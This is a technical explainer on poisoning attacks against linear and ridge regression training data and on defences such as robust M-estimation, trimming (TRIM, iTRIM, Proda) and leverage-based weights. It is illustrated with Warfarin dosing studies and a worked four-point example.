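# Sample reweighting as a defence against poisoned training data in weighted least squares and ridge regression

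## What does a sample weight do in a poisoned regression?

Linear regression is a statistical method for predicting one number, the response y, from others, the features x. A hospital might use it to predict a patient's weekly dose of a drug from age, body weight and genes. The model multiplies each feature by a coefficient, then adds up the products and a constant. Its prediction for sample i is ωᵀx_i + b, where ω is the vector of coefficients and b is the constant, called the intercept. The parameters θ consist of ω and b. Fitting the model means choosing θ using a training set, a collection of samples with known responses.

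For a given θ, the residual of training sample i is its observed response minus the model's prediction, r_i = y_i − (ωᵀx_i + b). Ordinary least squares picks the θ with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Squaring makes the problem easy to solve, but it also makes the solution sensitive to outliers. One residual of 10 adds as much to the sum as a hundred residuals of 1, so moving the line towards a single distant sample can lower the sum even when it worsens the fit to many others.

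Ridge regression adds a second term, λ‖ω‖², to what the fit minimises. The ridge penalty λ shrinks the coefficients towards zero, which biases them but keeps the solution stable when features nearly duplicate one another or outnumber the samples.

An attacker who controls part of the training set can exploit the squared residual's sensitivity to outliers. Sample reweighting defends against this by multiplying each squared residual by a sample weight β_i between 0 and 1, so that samples suspected of being poisoned have less influence on the fit. Trimming is the special case in which every weight is either 0 or 1.

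### Who poisons the data, and how

The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses "data poisoning" for any attack in which someone inserts or alters part of the training set. Attackers can often get this access easily. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, point to internet-connected sensors, which are easy to compromise, and to supply chains whose members are only partly trusted. Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks*, add crowdsourcing marketplaces, where organisations collect data from people they cannot vouch for. The attacker may be able to change the responses, the features or both, depending on how they gained access. Most studies of regression let the attacker change both but keep the poisoned values within the range of the clean data,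 since an impossible value such as a negative dose would reveal the attack.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and its settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing of these but may have similar data from elsewhere. Gray-box attackers fall in between. Researchers test defences mostly against white-box attackers to see the worst case. An attacker who knows the model may not know the defence. NIST's white-box category includes adaptive attacks, which attackers design knowing the defence in use, whereas Carnerero-Cano and colleagues study an attacker who knows the data and the model but not the defence.

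An attacker may aim to raise prediction error in general (an indiscriminate attack) or to change the predictions for particular samples and leave the rest alone (a targeted attack). NIST classifies these as availability and integrity attacks, respectively. The regression experiments in this section all concern indiscriminate attacks, so their figures describe error over a whole test set. A low average can hide a large error for a few people.

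The poisoning rate ε is the poisoned share of the training set, p/(n+p) for p poisoned and n clean samples. With 400 clean samples, a rate of 20% means 100 poisoned ones. Many experiments go no higher than 20%, on the argument that an attacker can realistically control only a small fraction of the participants. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues counter that sensors tend to come from a handful of suppliers and share the same flaws, so someone who can compromise one device can compromise many more with negligible effort. Which argument holds depends on where the data come from. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, count 59 contributors to an international dataset on the blood thinner Warfarin, each supplying 1.7% of it on average. About a dozen average contributors would have to collude to poison a fifth of that dataset,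 while a single software flaw might be enough to poison the same share of data from a fleet of identical sensors.

Choosing effective poisoned samples is a two-level problem, which *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) describes as a game between a leader and a follower. The attacker leads by picking the poisoned samples, and the learner follows by fitting the model to all the training data, clean and poisoned. The attacker wants to maximise the fitted model's error on clean data, so they have to judge each candidate sample by the fit it would produce. In ridge regression, that fit is easy to predict because it is unique and has a closed formula, but choosing the samples is still hard. With both numerical and categorical features, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues found that commercial solvers reached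 the true optimum only when there was a single poisoned sample and at most two features of each type.

Practical attacks therefore improve the poisoned samples step by step. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, start from random copies of clean samples and, in the more aggressive of their two set-ups, move each response to the opposite end of its range. They compute the direction in which a small change to a poisoned sample raises the model's error fastest, move the sample that way, refit the model and repeat until the error stops rising. Their strongest variants change both the features and the response. Because such a search can stop short of the optimum, the damage in published experiments is a lower bound on what the best possible attacker could do.

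### What poisoning did to Warfarin doses

Warfarin has a narrow safe range, with too much leading to bleeding and too little to clots. Jagielski and colleagues attacked models that predict a patient's dose from demographic details, other medication and two genes, using 1,400 records from a public dataset of 5,700 patients. They fitted ridge regression and LASSO, which penalises the absolute values of the coefficients instead of their squares, as ridge does. At a poisoning rate of 20%, they compared each patient's predicted dose with the dose the same kind of model had predicted before the attack.

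| Share of patients whose dose changed by at least the amount shown | Ridge | LASSO |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31.5% | 37.2% |
| 75% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| 50% | 151.0% | 139.3% |
| 25% | 274.2% | 224.1% |
| 10% | 459.6% | 358.9% |

A dose cannot fall by more than 100% without turning negative, so the larger figures almost certainly mean overdoses. The ridge penalty gave no meaningful protection, and ridge did worse than LASSO in the worse-hit half of patients. Even at a poisoning rate of 8%, doses changed by 75% for half of the patients. These figures assume a white-box attacker, and they measure the distance from the clean model's prediction, not from the dose that the patient needed.

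Müller and colleagues measured the second quantity with a far weaker attacker, who knew nothing about the model and had only a substitute dataset from the same field. The attack picks samples whose responses are near one end of the permitted range and moves those responses to the other end. Adding 2% poisoned samples raised the mean absolute error of ridge regression on the Warfarin data from 8.49 to 10.99, an increase of 29%. The proportion of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct dose fell by 22%. The harm is much smaller than in the 2018 study, but a single dishonest contributor could cause it, because 2% is roughly the average contributor's share of the data.

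Between these extremes, the damage rises steeply. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues attacked ridge regression on the same health data, with responses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The mean squared error (MSE) on clean, unseen patient data rose sixfold, from 0.0042 at their lowest poisoning rate (4%) to 0.0257 at their highest (20%).

### The weighted fit

Weights enter the fit at one place only. With N = n + p samples in all, weighted ridge regression in the form that Weerasinghe and colleagues use chooses the parameters that minimise

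(1/N) Σ β_i r_i² + λ‖ω‖².

A small β_i makes a large residual on sample i cheap, so the fit can pass far from that sample at little cost.

The solution takes a few lines to derive. Leave the intercept aside for a moment, so that θ is just ω. Let X be the matrix with one row of features per sample, y the vector of responses, and B the diagonal matrix with the weights β_1, …, β_N on its diagonal. The objective is then

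(1/N)(y − Xθ)ᵀB(y − Xθ) + λθᵀθ,

and its gradient with respect to θ is

−(2/N)XᵀB(y − Xθ) + 2λθ.

Setting the gradient to zero and multiplying by N/2 gives (XᵀBX + NλI)θ = XᵀBy, where I is the identity matrix, and hence

θ = (XᵀBX + NλI)⁻¹XᵀBy.

If λ is above zero, the inverse exists for any weights, because XᵀBX has no negative eigenvalues and the penalty adds Nλ to every eigenvalue. The objective is convex, so this θ minimises it.

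The scale of λ varies between papers, so the same value can mean penalties of quite different strength. The appendix of *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models* (2020) has the same formula with λ in place of Nλ, because its loss is a sum rather than an average. Jagielski and colleagues put a factor of one half in front of the squared coefficients.

The penalty normally leaves out the intercept, because penalising it would make the fit depend on where the scale for y has its zero, as *Algebraic and Statistical Properties of the Partially Regularized Ordinary Least Squares Interpolator* (2024) explains. To include an unpenalised intercept in the formula, one adds a column of ones to X and replaces the matching 1 in the identity matrix with 0. The usual shortcut, given for least squares in Hastie's *Ridge Regularization* (2020), is to centre the features and responses first and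 then ignore the intercept. In a weighted fit, the centring has to use weighted means, Σβ_i x_i/Σβ_i for the features and likewise for the responses. With unweighted means, a poisoned sample would still change the averages and so shift the fitted line, even at a weight of zero.

Two special cases show what the weights do. If every β_i is 1, then B is the identity matrix and the formula becomes (XᵀX + NλI)⁻¹Xᵀy, which is ordinary ridge regression. On poisoned data this is the undefended model. To see the effect of a zero, write the two products as sums over samples:

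XᵀBX = Σ β_i x_i x_iᵀ and XᵀBy = Σ β_i x_i y_i.

Sample i appears once in each sum, both times multiplied by β_i. Setting β_i = 0 removes it from both sums, so the fit is the same as if the sample had been left out, except that N still includes it, which makes the penalty slightly heavier for the remaining samples. A weight between 0 and 1 counts as a fraction of a sample, so two identical samples with weights of 0.5 have the same effect as one with a weight of 1.

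### Why a weight of 0.1 can be too large

Sample i contributes β_i r_i x_i to the gradient, the product of its weight, residual and features. If two samples have the same weight and residual but one has features ten times as large, its contribution is also ten times as large. Its weight would have to be cut to a tenth of the other's just to make the two contributions equal in size.

Statisticians call this potential for pull *leverage*. A sample has high leverage when its features lie far from those of the rest. Leverage is defined for unweighted least squares, where the fitted responses are ŷ = Hy and H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ is the hat matrix. The leverage of sample i is the i-th diagonal entry of H, written h_i. It lies between 0 and 1 and equals the amount by which the fitted response of sample i moves when its observed response moves by one unit. Leverage depends only on the features, so it takes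 no account of how they relate to the response, as *Fast and Robust Least Squares Estimation in Corrupted Linear Models* (2014) points out.

A made-up example has three clean samples, (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), which lie on a line of slope 1, and one poisoned sample, (10,−10). The model is a line through the origin, fitted with no ridge penalty. The poisoning rate of 25% is higher than in most experiments, and the example illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence of how often a defence works in practice. For a line through the origin, a sample's leverage is x_i² divided by the sum of the squared features, here 1 + 4 + 9 + 100 = 114. The clean samples have leverages of 0.009, 0.035 and 0.079, and the poisoned sample has a leverage of 0.877.

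Now let the clean samples keep a weight of 1 and give the poisoned sample a weight β. The solution above reduces to the weighted sum of the products x_i y_i over the weighted sum of the squares x_i²:

slope = (14 − 100β)/(14 + 100β).

The fitted slope is an average of the slopes y_i/x_i that the samples would each give on their own, with each sample's share proportional to β_i x_i². Every clean sample gives a slope of 1, and the poisoned sample gives −1.

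| Weight β of the poisoned sample | Its share of the fit | Slope | MSE on the three clean samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.877 | −0.754 | 14.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.781 | −0.563 | 11.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 3.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.067 | 0.867 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Halving the poisoned sample's weight β barely changes the slope. A weight of 0.1 brings the slope back above zero but leaves it closer to zero than to the true slope. This is because the weight multiplies the square of the feature, which is 100 at x = 10, so a weight of 0.1 still leaves 10, against a total of 14 for all the clean samples together. Even at a weight of 0.01, the poisoned sample has the same effect as a full-weight sample at (1, −1). Raising the slope to 0.9 would require reducing β to about 0.007.

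The same arithmetic holds with any number of features, as long as there is no penalty and the other samples keep a weight of 1. If a sample has leverage h at full weight, then at weight β its share of the fit is

βh/(1 − h + βh).

A sample's fitted response is a weighted average of its own observed response and the prediction from all the other samples. For a sample with a leverage of 0.05, a weight of 0.1 reduces the share of its own response almost exactly tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.005. For the poisoned sample, with its leverage of 0.877, the same weight only roughly halves the share, from 0.877 to 0.417. No single weight is therefore safe for every suspected sample, and the samples that can do the most harm need weights very close to zero.

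A sample with high leverage is not necessarily poisoned. A fifth sample at (10,10) would have exactly as much leverage as the poisoned one, but it would support the correct slope. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) distinguishes good leverage points, which follow the pattern of the majority, from bad ones, which do not. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) notes that the good ones improve the accuracy of the fit. A defender who gives them tiny weights for safety therefore loses some of the most informative samples in the data.

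An attacker does not always want the highest leverage available. Suppose the poisoned response can go no lower than −10 and the attacker can choose the feature. A sample at (x, −10) with full weight produces a slope of (14 − 10x)/(14 + x²), which is lowest near x = 5.4, where it is −0.927. At x = 10 the slope is only −0.754, even though the leverage is 0.877, compared with about 0.68 near x = 5.4. The sample near x = 5.4 pulls less strongly, but towards a steeper line. This is a small example of the two-level problem, in which the attacker works out the slope the learner will fit for each x and picks the x that makes it worst.

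A real defender must weight every sample without being able to see, as we can in the example, which weights should be zero. This is especially hard in the Warfarin data, which have 167 features once the categories become separate columns. Weerasinghe and colleagues assume that the defender has no samples known to be clean, does not know what attack to expect and cannot be sure that one has taken place. Müller and colleagues add that the defender does not know ε, which may well be zero, so a good weighting rule should also do little harm when the training set is clean. Residuals are an unreliable guide because they come from a fit that any poison has already distorted. A poisoned sample with enough leverage can pull the fitted line so close to itself that its own residual looks ordinary.

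## Can large residuals identify the poisoned samples?

Attackers usually raise a model's error by giving poisoned samples responses far from the true line. These samples have large residuals relative to that line, so the oldest weighting rules give small weights to samples with large residuals. But the defender can only measure residuals from the fitted line, which the poisoned samples may already have shifted.

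### Refitting until the weights settle

Fox and Weisberg (2018), in *Robust Regression in R*, describe a family of methods called M-estimation, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. M-estimation replaces the squared residual with a function ρ(r) that grows more slowly. At the minimum of Σρ(r_i), the derivative is zero, so Σψ(r_i)x_i = 0, where ψ is the derivative of ρ. If we now define the sample weight as β_i = ψ(r_i)/r_i, the condition becomes

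Σ β_i r_i x_i = 0,

which is exactly the condition that a weighted least squares fit satisfies. The difficulty is that the weights depend on the residuals, the residuals on the parameters, and the parameters on the weights. Iteratively reweighted least squares gets around this by repetition:

1. Fit the model, usually with every weight equal to 1.
2. Compute the residuals and divide them by an estimate of their typical size.
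3. Convert each scaled residual into a weight.
4. Refit the model with these weights, then return to step 2 until the parameters stop changing.

Step 2 is necessary because a residual of 5 is very large when typical errors are around 0.1 but small when they are around 50. A common estimate of the typical size is the median absolute residual divided by 0.6745, which matches the standard deviation when the errors are normally distributed. A few huge residuals hardly affect the median but would inflate the standard deviation.

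For step 3, the two best-known rules are Huber's weight and Tukey's biweight. With r as the scaled residual, Huber's weight is

β = min(1, k/|r|),

and Tukey's biweight is

β = (1 − (r/k)²)² if |r| ≤ k, and 0 otherwise.

The constant k sets how large a residual can get before the rule substantially lowers the sample's weight. Fox and Weisberg give the usual values as 1.345 for Huber and 4.685 for Tukey. With these values, both methods are 95% as efficient as ordinary least squares on clean data with normal errors, so using them on such data loses about as much precision as discarding one sample in twenty.

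| Scaled residual | Huber weight | Tukey biweight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0 |

Huber's weight never reaches zero. His ρ is quadratic for residuals up to k in magnitude and linear with slope k beyond that, so a larger residual gets weight k/|r|, which is always positive. The product of weight and residual therefore stays at k in magnitude however far away the sample lies. Tukey's ρ is flat beyond its cut-off, so a sample there gets zero weight and has no effect on the fit.

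Huber's objective is convex, so repeated refitting leads to the same minimum from any starting point. Tukey's loss is flat for large residuals, so its objective can have several local minima, and the one the fit reaches depends on the starting point. Fox and Weisberg therefore recommend starting Tukey's method from a fit that is already robust.

One comparison of the methods uses a classic dataset to predict the prestige of 45 occupations from income and education. Nobody poisoned these data, but two occupations, ministers and railroad conductors, distort the fit. Least squares gives an income coefficient of 0.60 with those two occupations and 0.87 without them. On the full data, Huber's method gives 0.70, which removes less than half of the distortion, and Tukey's, with a robust start, gives 0.78.

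### Masking

In the four-point example, the undefended line has a slope of −0.754. The table compares each sample's residual from that line with its residual from the true line, and gives the Huber weight for k = 2, computed from the unscaled residuals.

| Sample | Residual from the true line | Residual from the undefended line | Huber weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0 | 1.75 | 1 |
| (2,2) | 0 | 3.51 | 0.57 |
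| (3,3) | 0 | 5.26 | 0.38 |
| (10,−10) (poisoned) | −20 | −2.46 | 0.81 |

The poisoned sample has a smaller residual than two of the three clean ones, so Huber's rule gives it more weight than those two. Refitting with these weights moves the slope from −0.754 to −0.848, further from the correct value of 1. More rounds of reweighting move it to −0.881, where it stays.

The poisoned sample's high leverage masks it by making its residual small. A sample's leverage h is the weight of its own response in its fitted response, so its residual is 1 − h times its distance from the prediction of all the other samples. The poisoned sample lies 20 below the line through the clean samples, but its leverage is 0.877, so its residual is only 0.123 × 20 = 2.46.

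Huber's method fails here even if it starts from the correct line, where the poisoned residual is −20 and the clean residuals are 0. The poisoned sample gets a weight of 0.1, which gives a slope of 0.167, and in later rounds the slope keeps falling until it reaches −0.881 again. Huber's rule limits the product of weight and residual to k, but a sample's pull on the slope is that product times its feature. The poisoned sample's pull can therefore reach 10k, while the three clean samples together can reach at most k + 2k + 3k = 6k. Whatever the value of k, the line moves towards the poisoned sample until that sample's residual falls below k.

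The usual scaling makes the rule even less useful. The median absolute residual from the undefended line is 2.98, so the estimated scale is 4.42 and Huber's threshold is 1.345 × 4.42 = 5.95. All four residuals are below that, so every weight stays at 1 and the defended model is identical to the undefended one.

Tukey's biweight can succeed, but the result depends on the line it starts from. With an unscaled cut-off of 6, if it starts from the correct line, it gives the poisoned sample a weight of zero and the slope stays at 1. If it starts from the undefended line, it almost eliminates (3,3) instead, so the slope settles at about −0.958.

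Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, assessed Huber's method by its breakdown point, the smallest share of contaminated data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far off. Least squares has a breakdown point of zero, since one sample is enough. Rousseeuw pointed out that Huber's method does too, because one high-leverage sample can have the same effect.

Masking also happens without an attacker. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* describes a star dataset in which four giants tilt the least squares line downwards, although the ordinary stars follow an upward trend. Some ordinary stars have residuals as large as the giants', so nobody could pick out the giants by their residuals from that line. The giants lie far from a robust line fitted to the majority.

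Statisticians more often use "masking" for one outlier hiding another, and groups of similar outliers are harder to detect than single ones. If the attacker adds a second copy of (10,−10), the slope becomes −0.869. Deleting either copy only brings it back to −0.754, so a defender who tests samples one at a time would conclude that neither matters much. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) reviews work that found that how much two samples mask each other depends on their residuals, their leverages and the off-diagonal entries of the hat matrix. Those entries measure how far one sample's response moves the other's fitted value.

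### Trimming

The obvious remedy is to measure residuals from a line that the poisoned samples haven't distorted. For methods that alternate between fitting a model and looking for outliers, *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (2010) recommends starting from a fit more robust than ordinary least squares. Least trimmed squares, which Zuo (2022) traces to Rousseeuw (1984) in *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator*, is one way to get such a fit. It chooses the parameters that minimise the sum of the h smallest squared residuals, where h is at least half the number of samples. This gives h samples a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0.

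In the four-point example with h = 3, the best line is the correct one. It is the only line with a trimmed sum of zero, because it fits the three clean samples perfectly. Finding the best line is harder with more samples. With 400 clean and 100 poisoned samples, there are more than 10¹⁰⁷ ways to choose which 400 to keep.

*Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2017) applies trimming to deliberate attacks. Its method is for data with many features that vary in only a few directions. It first estimates those directions, using a trimmed fit so that poisoned samples cannot easily corrupt them, and then runs a trimmed regression on the reduced features. Each sample's weight can take any value between 0 and 1, as long as the weights add up to n, the number of clean samples. For a fixed line, the weighted loss is lowest when the n samples with the smallest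 residuals get weight 1 and the rest get 0, so intermediate weights are unnecessary.

They bound the expected difference between the predictions of the trimmed model and the true one by a quantity proportional to the noise variance times (1 + √(1/(1 − a)))², where a = p/n is the ratio of poisoned to clean samples. If the clean responses contain no noise, the bound is zero. The bound applies to the exact minimum, which takes exponential time to find. The practical version starts from a random choice of samples and may not reach that minimum, although it usually came close in their experiments.

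One of those experiments scored internet domains as malicious or harmless, using 91 features taken from a company's web traffic. The dataset had 18,000 samples, with three months of traffic for training and a fourth month for testing. The accuracy of ridge regression fell sharply beyond 4,000 poisoned samples, while the trimmed method stayed almost perfectly accurate until there were more than 10,000. However, even large errors in a score don't reduce accuracy here if the score stays on the correct side of 0.5.

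### TRIM

Jagielski and colleagues applied the same idea to ridge regression, LASSO and related models in a defence called TRIM. TRIM first fits the model to n of the N samples, chosen at random. It then computes the residuals of all N samples, keeps the n samples with the smallest residuals, and refits the model to them. It repeats this selection and refitting until the loss stops falling. The defender has to supply n, the number of clean samples, and so must know how many samples the attacker has added.

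The loss never rises from one round to the next, because neither choosing the samples with the smallest residuals for the current line nor refitting the line to them can increase it. There are finitely many subsets, so the loop must end, and in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments it ended within a few dozen rounds. Statisticians were already using the same step to compute least trimmed squares. *A Fast Algorithm for S-Regression Estimates* calls it the concentration step and notes that repeating it leads to a local minimum, which may not be the best one.

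The four points show how much this matters. When TRIM drops one sample, it has four possible starting subsets.

| Sample left out at the start | First slope | Sample with the largest residual | Final slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10,−10) | 1 | (10,−10) | 1 |
| (3,3) | −0.905 | (3,3) | −0.905 |
| (2,2) | −0.818 | (3,3) | −0.905 |
| (1,1) | −0.770 | (3,3) | −0.905 |

Only the start that leaves out the poisoned sample reaches the correct slope. The others, along with a start from the undefended line, all drop (3,3) and settle at a slope of −0.905. The MSE on the three clean samples is then 16.9, compared with 14.4 for the undefended model. Trimming makes the fit worse here because it removes a clean sample that partly offset the poisoned one.

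In a realistic dataset, a random initial subset almost never excludes every poisoned sample. With 400 clean and 100 poisoned samples, a random subset of 400 contains 80 poisoned ones on average, so TRIM's first fit is about as badly poisoned as the undefended model. TRIM can succeed only if this first fit is still accurate enough that poisoned samples are over-represented among the largest residuals. Each round can then remove more of them and improve the next fit. If the poisoned samples have enough leverage to pull the first fit towards them, their residuals are small, and TRIM can remove clean samples instead and make the fit worse with each round.

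The standard algorithm for least trimmed squares, fast-LTS, reduces this risk by starting from many small random subsets. In the example, trying all four starts and keeping the fit with the lowest loss would find the correct line, because its trimmed sum of squares is 0 and the wrong line's is 19.

### What TRIM's theorem guarantees

Jagielski and colleagues proved a bound, their Theorem 2, that holds for any attack. Let L* be the loss of the model fitted to the clean data alone, and let a = p/n, with a below 1. If θ̂ is the global optimum of TRIM's problem, then there is a set of (1 − a)n clean samples on which

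MSE(θ̂) ≤ (1 + a/(1 − a)) L*.

TRIM's problem allows any choice of n samples, including the n clean ones, so the loss at the global optimum is at most L*. At most p = an of the samples it keeps are poisoned, so at least (1 − a)n are clean. The squared residuals of these clean samples add up to at most the total for all n kept samples, which is at most nL*. Dividing by (1 − a)n gives an average of at most L*/(1 − a), which is the bound.

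At a = 0.2 the factor is 1.25. The poisoning rate ε divides by all the samples rather than only the clean ones, so a = 0.2 corresponds to a poisoning rate of 16.7%. At the 20% rate used in many experiments, a is 0.25 and the factor is 1.33. The factor grows without limit as the poisoning rate approaches one half. In ridge regression, L* also includes the penalty term, which makes the bound looser.

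This bound does not guarantee TRIM's result, for two major reasons. First, it applies to the global optimum, which TRIM may not find. In the four-point example, L* is zero, so a solution that satisfies the bound must fit two clean samples perfectly, yet three of the four starts end at a slope of −0.905.

The other gap is that the bound covers only some of the clean samples. For example, a line through the origin might again be fitted to n − 1 clean samples at (0,0), one clean sample at (1,1) and one poisoned sample at (1,−1). Dropping the poisoned sample gives a slope of 1 and a loss of zero. Dropping the clean sample at (1,1) instead gives a slope of −1 and also a loss of zero, so the residuals can't show which line is correct. Both solutions are global optima, and both satisfy the theorem because each line passes through the n − 1 samples at the origin.

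Jagielski and colleagues argue that when a is small, the error on the covered clean samples should be close to the error on all of them. That would be reasonable if the covered samples were a random subset, but they are the ones the line fits best. A dosing model could satisfy the bound and still be badly wrong for a small group of patients with a rare gene variant. Liu and colleagues place a stricter condition on the clean data. To recover the directions in which the features vary, they require that the number of poisoned samples plus the size of the largest group of clean samples lacking one of those directions be less than n. In the example, that sum is 1 + (n − 1) = n, so the condition fails.

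### The 2018 results

In experiments, TRIM did far better than its theorem guarantees. Jagielski and colleagues tested it on the Warfarin data, loan interest rates and house prices, at poisoning rates from 4% to 20%, using the strongest attack they had found for each model. For both ridge regression and LASSO, TRIM's MSE was at most 1% higher than that of the model trained on clean data. With LASSO on the house data it was 6.4% lower, presumably because trimming also removed some clean samples with large residuals.

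The older defences did much worse, especially with ridge regression on the house data, where the attack multiplied the MSE by 60:

| Defence | MSE with ridge regression on the house data |
|---|---|
| Huber regression | 3.28 times that of the undefended model |
| RONI | 18% above that of the undefended model |
| RANSAC | 4.66 times that of the model trained on clean data |
| TRIM | within 1% of that of the model trained on clean data |

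RONI rejects samples that worsen predictions on a small validation set, which may itself contain poisoned samples. RANSAC fits the model to random subsets of the data and searches for a subset whose fit leaves few outliers. According to Jagielski and colleagues, these methods fail because they are designed to detect obvious outliers, while the poisoned samples resemble the clean data. TRIM was the fastest defence, taking 0.02 seconds on the house data compared with 7.86 seconds for Huber regression.

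Müller and colleagues, however, found that Huber regression withstood their own attack on the Warfarin data. A 2% poisoning rate raised the mean absolute error of ridge regression by 29%, but raised that of Huber regression only from 8.40 to 8.46. This is probably because the attack changes only the responses of otherwise real samples, so the poisoned samples have ordinary leverage and large residuals, the situation Huber designed his method for. The strongest attacks in the 2018 study mostly changed the features as well.

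Jagielski and colleagues' 2018 tests favoured TRIM in two ways. They gave it the exact number of poisoned samples, and they optimised the attack against the undefended model, not against TRIM. Müller and colleagues later tested TRIM without the exact number and still found it effective, though sensitive to the defender's estimate of that number.

### When the number of poisoned samples is unknown

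A real defender has to guess how many samples to drop. Liu and colleagues argue that a lower bound on the number of clean samples is enough, because their analysis can treat any clean samples beyond that bound as poison the attacker chose not to use. The guarantee still holds, but the defender throws away good data. Müller and colleagues measured the effect of wrong guesses by poisoning three datasets at a rate of 4% and running TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%. The error on clean test data was lowest when the guess was right, because lower guesses left poisoned samples in the training set and higher guesses removed useful clean ones.

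Comparing values on held-out data, the usual way to tune such a setting, doesn't work here because the held-out data may be poisoned too. Müller and colleagues' method, iTRIM, uses the training loss instead. It runs TRIM with evenly spaced guesses at the amount of poisoned data, starting from zero, and records the loss on the samples TRIM keeps. While poisoned samples remain, each increase in the guess removes some very large residuals, and the loss drops steeply. Once they are gone, further trimming removes only ordinary samples and the loss hardly changes. iTRIM stops at the first guess where the loss differs from that of the previous guess by less than a threshold.

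The defender must also choose the threshold, but Müller and colleagues found that values from 0.0001 to 0.05 worked about equally well when they scaled all features and responses to lie between 0 and 1. They chose 0.001.

In tests on 26 datasets with seven kinds of model, TRIM used a fixed guess of 14% for the poisoning rate, while iTRIM searched for the rate up to the same figure. iTRIM did better throughout, and the gap was widest when the true rate was far below 14%. On the Warfarin data with 2% poisoned samples, iTRIM reduced the mean absolute error of ridge regression from 10.99 to 8.51, almost the clean model's 8.49. The proportion of patients with an acceptable predicted dose was 1% lower than without the attack, instead of 22% lower.

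These results come from an attack that produces very large residuals, which iTRIM depends on. In the four-point example, if TRIM finds the correct subset, the training MSE falls from 12.3 with no samples dropped to 0 with one dropped, so one is clearly the right number to drop. If TRIM starts from the undefended line, it discards clean samples, and the MSE falls from 12.3 to 6.3 and then to 2.0 as it drops zero, one and two samples. The loss keeps shrinking, with no sharp bend that would indicate how many samples to drop. Attacks designed to look inconspicuous may not produce a sharp bend either.

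*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) addresses the starting point instead. Its defence, Proda, draws many small random groups of samples, so that at least one group is very likely to be entirely clean. For each group, it fits a line, finds the n samples closest to that line and refits the model to them. It then keeps the refitted model with the lowest MSE. This deals with masking in the four-point example, where a group can be a single sample. Any clean sample gives a slope of 1, the three clean samples are then closest to the line, and their MSE of zero is lower than that of any alternative.

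The number of groups follows from the poisoning rate. A group of g samples is entirely clean with probability (1 − ε)^g, so the chance that m groups all contain some poison is

(1 − (1 − ε)^g)^m.

Wen and colleagues choose m so that this chance is below one in 100,000. At a poisoning rate of 20%, groups of six need an m of about 38, but groups of 50 need about 807,000. A group needs at least one more sample than there are features, so m rises steeply as features are added. For the 167 features of the Warfarin data, m would have to exceed 10¹⁷. Wen and colleagues reduced their datasets to between three and eight features for the defence tests, citing computational limits.

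Proda is faster than TRIM only in the worst case, in which TRIM would have to go through an exponential number of subsets. The Proda paper, which presents Proda as the faster method, estimates that TRIM takes 0.021 seconds on average, while Proda takes 0.037 seconds with groups of six on the house data and 807 seconds with groups of 50.

Proda also requires a guess about how many samples to keep. Wen and colleagues suggest assuming a poisoning rate of 20% as a realistic maximum. When the true rate was 20%, assuming 10% instead of 20% raised the MSE from 0.005 to 0.075 on the house data and from 0.003 to 0.104 on the Warfarin data.

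The low error figures are weak evidence for the defence because Wen and colleagues measured the error on the samples that the defence had kept, not on separate clean data. In several cases it was far below the error of a model trained on clean samples. A defence that keeps only the samples closest to its own fitted line will have a low error on those samples even if the line is wrong. In the four-point example, a defender who kept only (10,−10) would get a slope of −1 and zero error.

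## Should a sample with unusual features count for less?

Huber's rule fails on the four points because it limits the effect of a sample's residual but not the effect of the feature that multiplies it. A defender could instead give less weight to samples with unusual features, whatever their responses. These weights can be computed without a fitted line, so they don't depend on a line that the poison has already moved.

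### Leverage weights

Statisticians have combined the two ideas since the 1970s, in what they call generalised M-estimators. Yu, Yao and Bai (2014), in *Robust Linear Regression*, describe two of them, named after Mallows and Schweppe. Both use a leverage weight w_i = √(1 − h_i), where h_i is the sample's leverage. With Huber's function and r as the scaled residual, the sample weights work out as

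Mallows: β = w · min(1, k/|r|)

Schweppe: β = min(1, wk/|r|).

Mallows's rule multiplies Huber's weight by w, so a high-leverage sample loses weight even if it lies on the line. Schweppe's rule lowers the residual threshold from k to wk, so the same sample keeps its full weight if its residual is no larger than wk. Under both rules, the product of weight and residual can't exceed wk.

Leverage weights change the outcome on the four points. The weights are 0.996, 0.982 and 0.960 for the clean samples and 0.350 for the poisoned one. Under Huber's rule, the poisoned sample could pull with a force of up to 10k, against 6k for the three clean samples together. The leverage weights reduce these limits to 3.5k and 5.8k, so the clean samples now outweigh the poisoned one. With k = 2 and unscaled residuals, the slope converges to 0.48 under Mallows's rule and 0.50 under Schweppe's, compared with −0.881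 under Huber's. Both Mallows's and Schweppe's objectives are convex, so the starting line does not affect the result.

A second copy of (10,−10) undoes the improvement. Each copy makes the other look less unusual, so each has a leverage of only 0.467, and its leverage weight rises to 0.73. Together they can pull with a force of 14.6k, and Mallows's rule then gives a slope of −0.92. Masking can therefore affect leverage too, though two poisoned samples out of five is a very high rate.

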